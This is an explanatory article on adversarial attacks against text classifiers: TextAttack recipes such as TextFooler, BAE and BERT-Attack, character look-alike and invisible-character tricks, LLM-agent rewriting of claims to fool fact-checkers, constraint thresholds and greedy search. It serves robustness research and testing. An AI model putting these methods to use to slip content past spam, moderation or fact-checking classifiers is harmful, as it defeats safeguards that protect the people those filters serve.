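# Word-swap and sentence-perturbation attacks on text classifiers, and how their success is measured

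## What an attack on a text classifier is

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into fixed categories, such as positive and negative film reviews or spam and legitimate email. An attack changes a few characters, words or phrases in a text so that the classifier puts it in the wrong category, although a human reader would still understand it the same way. Researchers use these attacks to test a model's robustness and usually report a success rate, which means little unless the reader knows which changes they allowed.

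*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced an open-source library of such attacks, gives an example. The victim model (the model under attack) is a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It rates "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with a probability of 99%. An attack called TextFooler then replaces "perfect" with "spotless", and the model rates the new sentence negative with a probability that rounds to 100%. Both sentences express about equally strong praise.

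A text classifier takes a string of text and returns a probability for each category. The label is the category with the highest probability. Many attacks only need to send texts to the model and get its predictions back, according to *TextAttack* (Morris, Yoo and Qi, 2020), a second paper under that title, which describes the library's design. Each such request is called a query.

A text classifier first converts words into numbers. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) attacked a small film-review classifier. Its dictionary has 10,000 common words and one entry for all other words, and it turns each word of a review into a row of 128 numbers. A recurrent network processes the rows one at a time. The classifier then averages the network's outputs, and a final softmax layer converts the average into probabilities.

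Three pieces of vocabulary come up in almost every attack:

- A word embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word, like the 128 coordinates above; words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar lists.
- Cosine similarity compares two such lists u and v by the angle between them, as u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It works equally well on encodings of whole sentences.
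- A masked language model is a model trained to guess a hidden word from the words around it, which makes it a handy source of replacements that fit the context. BERT is one.

### The formal definition

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, start from a predictive model F and a text x that F classifies correctly. The attack looks for an altered text x_adv. A goal function G(F, x_adv) returns true or false according to whether the model's output on the altered text meets the attacker's goal. Constraints C_1 to C_n also return true or false, and each of them compares the altered text with the original. The attack has succeeded when

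G(F, x_adv) is true, and C_i(x, x_adv) is true for every i from 1 to n.

In the film-review example, G checks whether the model's label is no longer "positive". TextFooler's constraints check, among other things, that "spotless" is the same part of speech as "perfect" and that the two sentences have similar encodings. If the altered sentence fails any constraint, it does not count, even if it changes the model's label.

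F must also classify x correctly before the attack. The library skips any review the model already gets wrong, because there is no correct prediction to change.

Without the constraints, the definition is very easy to satisfy. Papernot and colleagues imposed essentially none, except that replacements had to come from the dictionary. By changing an average of 9.18 words per review, in reviews that averaged 71.06 words, they made the classifier get all 2,000 of its training reviews wrong. One review began "I wouldn't rent this one". The attack changed this to "Excellent wouldn't rent this one", and the model classified the review as positive. A human reader can still tell that the reviewer disliked the film, but the sentence does not read like something a person would write. Papernot and colleagues left grammar and meaning to future work.

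When Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search but tightened its constraints, the success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

The definition leaves out the correct label of x_adv, on the assumption that the label stays the same if the constraints hold. This is usually reasonable, but Morris and colleagues point out an exception. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label, so a change in the model's output is not an error.

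The goal function also fixes how specific the error has to be. In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong label, chosen in advance. For a classifier with two labels the two goals coincide, since there is only one wrong answer available; for a news classifier with four topics, the targeted version is harder. (The word is not used consistently. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of attacks on machine learning, call an attack targeted when it aims at particular inputs, and they have a separate term, error specificity, for the choice of wrong label.)

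### The four components

The definition says what counts as a success and leaves open how to find one. TextAttack therefore builds every attack from four parts:

- The **goal function** scores the model's output and decides whether the attack has succeeded.
- The **constraints** decide whether an altered text is acceptable, given the original.
- The **transformation** takes a text and returns a list of possible alterations, for instance every version with one word replaced by a synonym.
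- The **search method** decides which alterations to try on the model and which to build on.

The parts work in a loop. The transformation generates candidates, and the constraints filter out some of them. The search method queries the victim model with remaining candidates, and the goal function scores the outputs. If no candidate has succeeded, the search continues from a promising one until it succeeds or runs out of options.

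An attack recipe is a fixed choice of all four parts. Most recipes, such as TextFooler, reproduce a published attack. Many recipes share parts, so a researcher can often make a new attack by exchanging one of them. In the TextAttack paper, Morris and colleagues explain that someone who wants to use TextFooler against a translation system needs only a new goal function, such as one that requires every word of the output to change.

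Because recipes are modular, two of them may differ in their search, their source of synonyms and the strictness of their constraints all at once. The TextAttack documentation therefore advises against comparing recipes directly, since a higher success rate may only reflect looser constraints.

### Altered texts and texts written from scratch

All of these attacks alter an existing text, and the alteration is called a perturbation. The term "adversarial example" covers both these altered texts and inputs that someone writes from scratch to fool a model, as TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* explains.

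How much this restriction matters depends on the attacker. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) lists five levels of freedom an attacker might have. The strictest allows only changes to a given input that no human could detect. The second allows visible changes as long as the content survives. The other three allow any input that looks genuine, any input that carries some required content, or any input at all. The paper's example of the second level is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to get past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers want the pirate to succeed and don't mind if the picture is oddly cropped.

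Most word-swap attacks fall under that second rule, often with the added requirement that the result not look suspicious. Some real attackers are bound by this rule, such as a spammer who has to get one particular message through a filter. A spammer who would be happy to get any advertisement through can write a new one instead. Gilmer and colleagues criticize much of the research on defences for assuming small changes to a given input without naming an attacker who would be limited to them. They are mainly discussing images, but the criticism also applies to text, where a low success rate for word swaps is little evidence that a classifier would stop a spammer who writes a new message.

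### What the attacker can learn from the model

Attacks also differ in how much access to the victim model they require. *Learning to Attack* (2020) distinguishes four levels.

| Level | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|
| Gradient-based (white-box) | Full knowledge of the model, including its internal parameters |
| Score-based | The probability of each label |
| Decision-based (hard-label) | The predicted label only |
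| Blind | Nothing |

A gradient measures how much the output would change if each input number changed slightly. Papernot and colleagues used gradients to find the direction in which a given word's embedding should shift to make the current label less likely, then picked the dictionary word that lay most nearly in that direction. An attacker without gradients has to try swaps and check the output. If the probability of "positive" drops from 99% to 70% after one swap, an attacker who can see the scores knows that the swap helped. In a hard-label attack, the attacker sees only the label "positive" both times and learns almost nothing, which is why *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) calls this the most challenging attack setting.

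An attacker who lacks full access to the victim classifier can train a substitute that imitates it, attack the substitute with full knowledge of how it works, and try the resulting texts on the victim. Some of them will work there too.

White-box attacks come closest to a worst case, and Biggio and Roli recommend them for that purpose. Score-based and hard-label attacks are closer to what an outsider could do to a commercial service, particularly under a query budget, which caps the number of requests. Biggio and Roli also note that even this outsider knows what the classifier is for, and therefore roughly what kind of data its makers trained it on.

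### Why text has no invisible change

Small changes that fool a model became famous through images, where "small" has an obvious meaning. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) treated an image x as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. They looked for the smallest change r, measured by its ordinary length ‖r‖, that made the network give x + r a chosen wrong label. For one well-known image network, the average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 per pixel. The altered pictures shown in the paper looked the same as the originals, but the network labelled them as ostriches.

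This method fails for text in two ways. First, pixel values can change by tiny amounts, but no word is 0.0065 away from "perfect". Papernot and colleagues found that the gradient pointed to a location in the embedding space where there was usually no word. Second, readers can see the change. Two different strings of words are never completely indistinguishable, as Morris and colleagues put it, so a text attack cannot require that nobody notices.

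The one way to change a text without a reader seeing the difference is to change its underlying character codes. Computers store many characters that look identical on screen, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a", and some that do not show at all. *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023) singles out an attack by Boucher and colleagues that uses such characters to produce text a reader cannot tell from the original. According to *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), the attack works because these characters are missing from the model's vocabulary, so the software that splits text into pieces for the model produces "unknown" markers or the wrong fragments.

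For everything else, researchers had to replace "indistinguishable" with "similar", and they did so in two ways.

**Similarity by appearance.** The altered text should look almost the same as the original, perhaps with a few letters changed, as in a typing error. DeepWordBug, for example, inserts, deletes, swaps and substitutes characters. People cope well with such changes. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) replaced characters with look-alikes and found that this hurt several language systems badly but human readers mildly or not at all. The standard objection is that a spellchecker in front of the model undoes much of the damage. A small visual change can also alter the meaning, as when "now" becomes "not".

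Under **similarity by meaning**, which TextFooler uses, the altered text should be a paraphrase of the original, however different it looks. A spellchecker can't catch a substitute such as "spotless", because it is a correctly spelled word. Checking whether the meaning has survived requires a judgment. In automated runs, another language model usually makes it by comparing encodings of the two texts. That model also makes errors, so an attack can succeed by finding a sentence that fools both it and the classifier.

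The division is useful but rough. The TextBugger recipe mixes typing errors with synonyms. TextAttack's explanatory page lists HotFlip under appearance, although the library's version swaps whole words. Some changes are small in both appearance and meaning. For example, changing "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" to "Skip the films…" changes the classifier's prediction.

### From spam filters to TextAttack

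Attacks on text classifiers predate the image attacks of 2013, where accounts of the field often begin. Biggio and Roli trace the field to work on spam filters from 2004 and 2005, which showed that a few well-chosen changes could get an email past a simple classifier and leave it readable. Spammers were already misspelling suspicious words and adding harmless ones. Szegedy and colleagues then found the effect in deep networks for images and named the altered inputs "adversarial examples", and in 2016 Papernot and colleagues applied the method to a neural network that classified film reviews. Many text attacks followed in the next four years, but most had separate code and were tested on different models and data, so nobody could compare them fairly. In 2020 TextAttack, from the University of Virginia and MIT, put 16 of them into one framework. It is one of two notable Python libraries for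 attacking text classifiers, according to *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024); the other, OpenAttack, supports more kinds of attack, including some that rewrite whole sentences. TextAttack's 2026 documentation lists 24 recipes, including the invisible-character attack and versions for French, Spanish and Chinese. Its *Releases* page also lists the addition of a tool that alters prompts for large language models. The current version, 0.3.11, dates from August 2026, and the TextAttack package page still labels the software "alpha".

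## How altered sentences are generated

The quality of an altered sentence depends on the transformation and the constraints. A crude transformation can still produce good sentences if strict constraints follow it. But some well-known recipes have a loose transformation and almost no constraints.

### Changing characters

DeepWordBug edits the letters within words. TextAttack's version swaps two neighbouring letters ("perfect" becomes "pefrect"), substitutes a random letter ("perfezt"), deletes one ("perfct") or inserts one ("perfiect"). Because the letters are random, an edit sometimes produces a different real word, such as "fan" for "fun".

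TextBugger uses five kinds of edit. It inserts a space inside a word ("per fect"), because software for English usually splits text at spaces. It deletes a letter or swaps two adjacent letters, but never changes the first or last letter. It replaces a character with a look-alike ("o" with "0", "a" with "@") or an adjacent key on the keyboard ("m" with "n"). It also replaces whole words with one of their five nearest neighbours in a word embedding. TextAttack's version keeps the look-alikes but omits the adjacent keys. Another TextAttack recipe, which imitates common typing errors, does use adjacent keys and by default changes only one word per text.

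Misspelled words work for the same reason as invisible characters: they are usually missing from the model's vocabulary. The Bad Characters recipe, based on the attack by Boucher and colleagues, gets the same effect without a visible misspelling. TextAttack offers four versions of it:

- Look-alikes replace a letter with a character from another alphabet. This is the default.
- Invisible characters add codes that take up no space on the screen.
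- Deletion controls add a character together with a code that erases it from the display.
- Reordering controls store the letters in one order and display them in another.

By default, the recipe makes at most one such change per text. How closely a look-alike resembles the original character depends on the table that pairs them. The table in OpenAttack, the other main library, pairs the Latin "e" with an identical-looking letter, but it also pairs the digit 8 with "Ȣ", which a careful reader would notice.

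### Swapping words

**Embedding neighbours.** TextFooler draws substitutes for each word it attacks from the 50 words whose embedding vectors have the highest cosine similarity to that word's vector. Ordinary embeddings place antonyms close together because they appear in similar contexts, such as "a good film" and "a bad film". *Breaking BERT* (2021) describes this as a major challenge for choosing synonyms from embeddings. To reduce this problem, TextFooler uses counter-fitted vectors, which are made by adjusting an existing embedding with lists of known synonyms and antonyms to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

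This helps with antonyms but not with context, because each word still has the same vector in every sentence. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, give the example "The restaurant service was poor". A method that ignores the rest of the sentence might replace "poor" with "broke", which can describe a person without money but not a restaurant's service. They also show that TextFooler changed "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises".

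**Dictionaries.** PWWS uses WordNet, a hand-built database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, one set for each sense of a word. The attack can replace "film" with "movie", but the set for a different sense of "film" may supply an unsuitable word. The original attack also swapped named entities, such as people and places. TextAttack's version omits these swaps because they require the full dataset and the correct labels in advance.

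The PSO recipe uses HowNet, which describes each sense of a word by small units of meaning called sememes. Words with matching sememes can replace each other. The paper behind the recipe claims that this method produces more candidates and preserves meaning better. The library reads the substitutes from a stored list and does not analyze sememes during an attack.

BAE hides the word and keeps the 50 most likely predictions from BERT, a masked language model, as candidate replacements. For the film sentence above, it produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises", which is a little odd but readable.

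BERT-Attack also takes its candidates from BERT, but handles rare words differently. BERT splits an uncommon word into pieces and predicts each piece separately, so *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) lists every combination of the predicted pieces and ranks them by how plausible they are under the language model. With K predictions for each of t pieces, there are K^t combinations. The paper used K = 48, which gives 110,592 combinations for a three-piece word. This is probably a large part of why TextAttack's developers marked the recipe "super slow". The library now defaults to K = 8, which gives 512 combinations for the same word, so results from the default settings do not reproduce the published attack.

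Masked models have a serious problem with antonyms. Garg and Ramakrishnan's example is "the food was good". Once "good" is gone, the model estimates

P(word | "the food was ___")

and nothing in that expression refers to the deleted word. "Bad" is grammatical there and common in such sentences, so it gets a high probability. If the sentence went on "and we will definitely come back", the remaining words would favour "good". But in a short review the deleted word is often the only evidence of what the writer thought, and an attack on a sentiment classifier looks for exactly those words. The attack then makes matters worse by preferring candidates that lower the probability of the original label. A real synonym may hardly change that probability, whereas an antonym will change it a lot.

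To deal with this, BAE relies on a filter that compares encodings of the whole sentence before and after the change, while *BERT-ATTACK* removes antonyms with a dictionary, though only for sentiment classification. TextAttack's version of BERT-Attack has no antonym check among its constraints, and its sentence filter is very loose.

**Inserting and merging.** A masked model can also fill a blank where there was no word. One mode of BAE inserts a word to the left or right of an existing one, and another replaces a word and then inserts a second beside it. TextAttack implements only the mode that replaces words. CLARE can replace a word, insert one, or merge two adjacent words, so that "really good" might become "great". TextAttack's version of CLARE considers up to 50 candidates for each operation and requires a minimum language-model probability of 0.0005 for a replacement and 0.005 for a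 merge, with no minimum for an insertion. Unlike a word swap, inserting or merging can change the length of the text.

**Gradients.** HotFlip requires full access to the victim model. It represents each position in the text as a list with one entry per vocabulary word, which is 1 for the word that is there and 0 for all the others. The gradient then gives a number g(i, w) for each position i and word w. It estimates how fast the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is, would rise as that entry increased. Replacing word a with word b at position i changes the loss by roughly

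g(i, b) − g(i, a).

One gradient calculation ranks every possible word swap in the text. The ranking is approximate because it assumes the model's output changes linearly near the current text, and swapping a word is a large change. The attack therefore still has to test the top-ranked swaps on the model.

HotFlip uses gradients to choose word swaps, but gradients don't measure meaning, so it relies on strict constraints to preserve it. The original paper, as quoted in TextAttack's code, reports that one or two swaps produced only 41 acceptable examples, or 2% of the correctly classified test sentences.

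**Inflections and other small rules.** Morpheus changes only the inflection of a word, such as "jumps" to "jumped" or "jumping". It targets translation systems and tries to minimize BLEU, which measures how much a system's translation overlaps with a reference translation. The CheckList recipe switches between contractions and their full forms ("isn't" and "is not") and replaces names, numbers and places with others. TextAttack's Chinese recipe also replaces characters with others that sound alike.

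### Rewriting whole sentences

The simplest sentence-level attack adds a distractor sentence and leaves the original text unchanged. For example, an attacker might add "My neighbour hated the film she saw last week" to a positive review. The new sentence is about a different film, so a reader should still judge the review positive, but a classifier that relies mostly on words like "hated" may change its label. The added sentence must be irrelevant to the original verdict, because adding something like "I hated it" would change the review's meaning, and a changed label would no longer show that the classifier had made a mistake.

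In syntactically controlled paraphrasing, a model rewrites a sentence to follow a given grammatical pattern. For example, "The acting is superb, although the plot is thin" can become "Although the plot is thin, the acting is superb". An attacker can try several patterns and keep any version that the classifier gets wrong. Back-translation translates the text into another language, such as German, and then back into English. It is easy to run, but the attacker has little control over what changes, and errors from both translations end up in the result.

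Recent attacks instruct a large language model to rewrite the text. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes such attacks on four fact-checking systems. Each system takes a claim of one or two sentences, retrieves evidence, and labels the claim true or false. The attacker sees only the label and may make ten attempts per claim.

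One language-model agent rewrites the claim, and a second revises the first agent's instructions based on the outcome, including which checks the rewrite failed. A rewrite counts only if it passes a similarity threshold, a yes-or-no check that the central assertion is unchanged, and a check for grammar and readability. In the paper's worked example, the first rewrite is not similar enough to the original, the second is similar enough but the system still labels it correctly, and the third succeeds. After the fifth attempt, the rewriting agent's temperature, which controls how random its wording is, rises from 1.0 by 0.1 per attempt.

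This method succeeded on 19.95% to 40.34% of claims against the systems built on modern language models. Word-swap and character attacks from TextAttack succeeded on at most 3.90%. Rewriting succeeded 97.02% of the time against an older system that searches for evidence by matching words.

Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with word swaps is uneven. The older word-swap attacks need probabilities, which the fact-checkers don't provide, so the researchers ran them on substitute models and tried the resulting texts on the fact-checkers. The gap in success rates therefore reflects both the benefit of rewriting and the disadvantage of using substitute models. Rewriting without the second agent still achieved success rates between 14.55% and 35.92%, so most of the success doesn't depend on refining the instructions. TREPAT, an earlier rewriting method, also uses a language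 model for its first drafts, but it needs probabilities to search among them.

Rewriting a sentence can change its word order, structure and tone, which a list of synonyms can't do. It can also work with very few queries. In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), TextFooler averaged 166 queries per text against BERT on short film-review sentences and 1,134 on long reviews. The tasks differ, so these figures are only roughly comparable with a budget of ten queries.

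Rewriting a whole text gives an attacker less control than swapping words. A word swap leaves a record of exactly what changed, and a program can test each pair of words. After a rewrite there may be no pairs left to test. TextAttack's embedding-distance constraint, for example, works only when one word replaces another at the same position. Someone or something must instead judge whether the whole text keeps its meaning, and that judgment is harder to verify. Bethany and colleagues built a defence that targets hedging and complicated sentences, two patterns they found in successful rewrites. It is doubtful that hedging preserves meaning, since "X may have caused Y" is a weaker claim than "X caused Y", and a fact-checker could reasonably give the two different labels.

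A failed rewriting attack is also harder to interpret. With a fixed list of synonyms, a researcher knows which substitutions were available. A language model has no such list, and at a temperature of 1.0 or more, a second run will produce different sentences.

### How constraints filter the candidates

*The importance of constraints*, a tutorial for the TextAttack library, states that "when determining the efficacy of an attack, constraints are everything". Its main example is a constraint that allows only swaps between names. In a news story about pensions, the attack turned "Turner" into "Knapp" and "Mogul" into "Titan", and the classifier changed its label from business to science and technology. The altered text is still plainly a business story, but it is no longer about the same companies, so the same swaps would be unacceptable in an attack on a fact-checker.

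**Protected words.** Some constraints apply before the transformation runs, which avoids generating candidates that would fail anyway. Nearly every classification recipe prohibits changes to stopwords, which are very common words such as "the" and "of". Jin and colleagues say this is important for keeping the grammar intact. It also protects negation, since TextFooler's list contains "not", "never", "no" and "without". The list also contains "hundred" and "empty", though the reason is unclear. Most recipes also prevent the same word from being changed twice, because it could otherwise drift far from its original meaning through a chain of near-synonyms.

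Other constraints of this kind prevent changes to words below a minimum length or cap the share of words that may change. TextAttack lets users combine such a cap with a minimum number of allowed changes, because 10% of a very short text may be less than one word. In tasks with two inputs, a recipe can leave one of them unchanged. For example, when the model must decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, TextFooler changes only the second.

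The DeepWordBug recipe limits the amount of change by edit distance, which counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. It allows 30, which is generous for a short text such as "Perfect performance by the actor", with only 32 characters. The recipe changes each word at most once, and even a swap of two letters counts as only two edits, so the limit can't take effect until the attack has changed more than 15 words.

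BERT-Attack instead allows changes to at most 40% of the words. Its authors told TextAttack's developers that this limit hardly matters because most attacks need few changes, and that it mainly saves queries on difficult texts. TextAttack also has constraints based on BLEU and two similar overlap scores, but none of its classification recipes uses them.

**Grammar.** A part-of-speech filter requires the new word to belong to the same class as the old one. By default, TextAttack's filter also allows nouns and verbs to replace each other, which may be how "offers" became "citations" in the film sentence. The TextFooler paper doesn't mention this exception, but TextAttack's filter is adapted from TextFooler's released code.

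The library can also run a grammar checker, LanguageTool, which by default allows no more errors than the original text had, or a model trained to recognize acceptable sentences. The main recipes use neither. Two older recipes, by Alzantot and colleagues and by Kuleshov and colleagues, use a language model to reject improbable wording.

A word-distance constraint sets a minimum cosine similarity between the old word's vector and the new one's. Jin and colleagues report a threshold of 0.7 for TextFooler, which they describe as a balance because a lower threshold gives more varied candidates but less similar sentences. TextAttack's developers examined TextFooler's released code, ran tests and concluded that the real value was 0.5, which their version uses. Words without a known vector pass this constraint by default, so it does little to exclude misspellings.

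**Similarity of sentences.** The most important filter for meaning converts both texts into vectors with a sentence encoder, usually Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, and compares them. TextAttack can use the cosine itself or an angular similarity:

angular similarity = 1 − arccos(cosine) / π.

The similarity score is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0.5 for vectors at right angles. The default threshold is 0.8, which allows angles of up to 36 degrees.

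TextFooler's released code omitted the division by π when converting the angle between two sentence embeddings into a similarity score. With the correct formula, its threshold of 0.5 would have allowed angles up to 90 degrees, but the code allowed only 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. TextAttack uses the correct formula with a threshold of 0.841, which gives the same 29-degree limit.

BAE's code was adapted from TextFooler's, so the developers applied the same correction, which changed the published threshold from 0.8 to 0.936. The corrected threshold is an angular similarity, but the recipe compares it with a cosine similarity and so allows an angle of about 21 degrees. Comparing it with an angular similarity would allow about 11 degrees, and the paper's published threshold, a cosine of 0.8, would allow about 37.

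Three other settings matter as much as the threshold:

- **The window.** TextFooler, BAE and CLARE compare only the 15 words around the change, so that one swap in a long review doesn't disappear among hundreds of identical words.
- **Short texts.** In TextAttack's versions of these three recipes, a text of fewer than 15 words automatically gets a similarity of 1. "Perfect performance by the actor" would therefore pass without any comparison. This affects whole datasets: in the two sentence-pair datasets that Jin and colleagues used, the average length is 8 and 11 words.
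- **The reference text.** TextFooler compares each new version with the version just before it. Several small changes can each pass and still add up to a large one. BAE's authors did the same, but TextAttack's version of BAE always compares with the original.

A sentence encoder also has biases of its own. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's tests of BAE against BERT on long film reviews, the average similarity to the original was 0.93 when BAE inserted words and 0.84 when it replaced them. They attribute the difference to insertions keeping all the original words in order. But an insertion can do that and still reverse the meaning, as when "hardly" is added before "good".

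### What the main recipes require

The table gives the settings in TextAttack's code. All nine recipes also prohibit changes to stopwords and repeated changes to the same word.

| Recipe | Limits on words or characters | Minimum sentence similarity | Largest angle allowed | Difference from the published attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Word cosine 0.5; same part of speech, or noun for verb | 0.841 (angular) | 29° | Paper gives a word cosine of 0.7 |
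| BAE | Same part of speech, or noun for verb | 0.936 (cosine) | 21° | Paper gives 0.8; only one of four modes included |
| BERT-Attack | At most 40% of words | 0.2 (cosine) | 78° | Authors varied the threshold by dataset; no antonym filter |
| CLARE | Minimum language-model probability | 0.7 (cosine) | 46° | Same similarity threshold |
| TextBugger | Five nearest neighbours for word swaps | 0.8 (angular) | 36° | Paper uses cosine and a different embedding |
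| HotFlip | At most two words; word cosine 0.8; same part of speech, or noun for verb | None | – | Paper does not allow noun for verb |
| DeepWordBug | Edit distance 30 | None | – | Same edit distance |
| PWWS | None | None | – | No swaps of named entities |
| PSO | None | None | – | Not noted in the code |

BERT-Attack and TextAttack differ in both the similarity threshold and when they apply it. BERT-Attack first generated all its adversarial texts and then discarded those with low similarity, using thresholds between 0.4 and 0.7 for data such as long film reviews and between 0 and 0.2 for data such as short sentence pairs. TextAttack uses 0.2 everywhere and applies it during the search. Filtering during the search lets an attack look for another candidate when one fails the similarity check, whereas filtering afterwards only removes successes.

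### One sentence through the filters

Suppose TextFooler attacks the review "I went with two friends on Friday night, and all of us thought it was a fine film". The classifier gives it a 96% probability of being positive, and the attack has picked "fine" as the word to replace. The review has 18 words, so the sentence filter applies. The table shows how six of the 50 candidate replacements fare under TextAttack's thresholds. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

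| Candidate | Word cosine (at least 0.5) | Part of speech | Sentence similarity (at least 0.841) | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| okay | 0.43, rejected | | | |
| penalty | 0.58 | Noun, rejected | | |
| slender | 0.52 | Adjective | 0.82, rejected | |
| excellent | 0.74 | Adjective | 0.95 | 98% |
| decent | 0.63 | Adjective | 0.93 | 71% |
| delicate | 0.56 | Adjective | 0.88 | 44% |

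"Okay" would have been a sensible substitute for "fine", but its vector is too far away. "Penalty" is close to another sense of the word but fails because it is a noun. "Slender" fits the grammar but changes the sentence's encoding too much.

Only the other three reach the classifier. "Delicate" lowers the probability of "positive" below 50%, so the label changes to negative and the attack succeeds. If several candidates had changed the label, TextFooler would have chosen the one that kept the sentence most similar to the original. If none had, it would have kept the one with the lowest probability of "positive" and moved on to another word.

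At the paper's threshold of 0.7, only "excellent" would pass, and it makes the classifier more confident that the review is positive. The attack would have to try changing another part of the sentence.

BAE could give a worse result on the same review. Without "fine", the sentence doesn't indicate whether the friends liked the film, so BERT may well suggest "bad". Both words are adjectives, and BAE doesn't limit the distance between them. In a window of 15 words, 14 are unchanged, so the cosine between the encodings might be 0.95, which is high enough to pass. The classifier would then label the review negative, and the attack would be counted as a success even though the label is correct.

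## How the search picks which words to change

Once the transformation and the constraints have settled which swaps are allowed, the search method has to find a combination of them that changes the label. If a text has W words and each word has T substitutes, every position has T + 1 options, because the original word may also stay. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, give the number of altered versions as

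(T + 1)^W − 1.

If each word in a ten-word sentence can stay as it is or be replaced by one of eight substitutes, there are 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, possible versions. Testing them all at a thousand queries per second would take about 40 days. With the 50 candidates per word that TextFooler starts from, there would be about 1.2 × 10^17 versions. Filters remove many of these candidates, but a practical search still tests only a tiny fraction of the versions of anything longer than a short sentence, so a successful one may exist even when the search fails.

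### Greedy search with word importance ranking

Plain greedy search tries every allowed swap at every position, keeps the one that lowers the correct label's probability the most, and repeats from there. For the ten-word sentence, the first round takes 80 queries and the second takes 72. Changing all ten words takes 440. The number of queries grows with the square of the text's length, so long reviews need many more.

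Word importance ranking is a kind of greedy search that needs fewer queries. The attack first estimates how much each word matters to the prediction, then goes through the words once in order of importance. On the same sentence, it needs at most 10 queries for the ranking and 80 for the swaps. Thirteen of the 24 recipes in TextAttack's documentation work this way, including TextFooler, BAE, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug.

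TextFooler estimates a word's importance by deleting it. Let F_Y(X) be the probability that the model gives the correct label Y for the text X, and let X∖w be the text without the word w. If the label is still Y after the deletion, the importance is the drop in probability:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w).

If the deletion already changes the label to some other label Z, the formula adds the rise in the probability of Z:

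I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)].

The extra term can change the ranking only when there are more than two labels. With two, the probabilities sum to 1, so the term only doubles the scores of words that already ranked highest. Suppose a news classifier with more labels gives "business" 60% and "sport" 10%. Deleting one word lowers "business" to 35%, but it remains the top label, so the word scores 0.25. Deleting another word lowers "business" only to 40% but raises "sport" to 45%, so that word scores 0.20 + 0.35 = 0.55 and ranks higher.

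The whole algorithm, as Jin and colleagues published it, has six steps:

1. Rank: delete each word in turn, query the model and compute the importance. Sort the words from most to least important, then drop the stopwords.
2. Propose: take the next word on the list and look up its nearest neighbours in the embedding.
3. Filter: discard candidates that are the wrong part of speech or change the sentence's encoding too much.
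4. Query: send each remaining version to the model.
5. Keep the best edit: if any version changes the label, return the one most similar to the original. Otherwise keep the version with the lowest probability for the correct label, but only if that is lower than before the swap.
6. Stop if the label has changed. If not, go back to step 2 with the next word. If no words remain, return nothing.

The algorithm never updates the ranking or reconsiders an earlier edit. The ranking also takes a fixed number of queries for a given text, and longer texts need more. On fake-news articles, which average 885 words, TextFooler needed 4,403 queries per article against BERT, and roughly a fifth of them must have been spent deleting words to rank them.

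### Two runs on a short review

In an invented example, a classifier gives the review "A charming film with a clever script" a 94% probability of being positive. The attack uses one query to get this prediction and seven more to rank the words.

| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| charming | 61% | 0.33 |
| clever | 70% | 0.24 |
| film | 92% | 0.02 |
| with | 93% | 0.01 |
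| a (either one) | 94% | 0.00 |
| script | 95% | −0.01 |

Without the stopwords, the order is "charming", "clever", "film", "script".

In a successful run, four substitutes for "charming" pass the filters: "delightful" (95%), "lovely" (94%), "cute" (72%) and "quaint" (66%). None changes the label, so the attack keeps "quaint", which lowers the probability most. Three substitutes for "clever" also pass: "smart" (60%), "crafty" (45%) and "cunning" (38%). The last two change the label to "negative". If the sentence encoder scores the version with "crafty" as closer to the original, the attack returns "A quaint film with a crafty script", even though "cunning" lowers the probability further. The run takes 1 + 7 + 4 + 3 = 15 queries.

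**A run that fails.** Now suppose a stricter limit on word distance leaves only close synonyms.

| Word | Versions queried | Decision | Queries so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| (original and deletions) | | | 8 |
| charming | delightful 95%, lovely 94% | Keep "charming", since neither lowers the probability | 10 |
| clever | smart 90% | Swap | 11 |
| film | movie 89% | Swap | 12 |
| script | screenplay 91% | Keep "script" | 13 |

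The attack ends at "A charming movie with a smart script", which the model still rates 89% positive, and returns nothing. It used fewer queries than the successful run because the filters left fewer substitutes to test. The remaining substitutes allow 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 − 1 = 23 altered versions of the review, and the attack tried five of them.

### Other ways to rank the words

An important word is useful to the attack only if it has a good substitute, so PWWS scores each word on both its importance and its best substitute. It replaces the word with a marker for an unknown word, measures how much the classifier's probability for the correct label drops, and multiplies that by the largest drop that any of the word's substitutes causes. This requires querying every substitute before the first edit. DeepWordBug uses the same marker but scores words by the first drop alone.

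An attacker with full access to the model can replace the deletion queries with a gradient. One backward pass gives the gradient for every word. The attack scores each word's importance by the length of its gradient, averaged over the pieces if the model splits the word. TextAttack's A2T recipe ranks words this way. When Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on Yelp reviews with substitutes from an embedding, using gradients cut the average number of queries from 189 to 55. As with HotFlip, the gradient only guides the search, and the attack still has to query the model with the substitutes.

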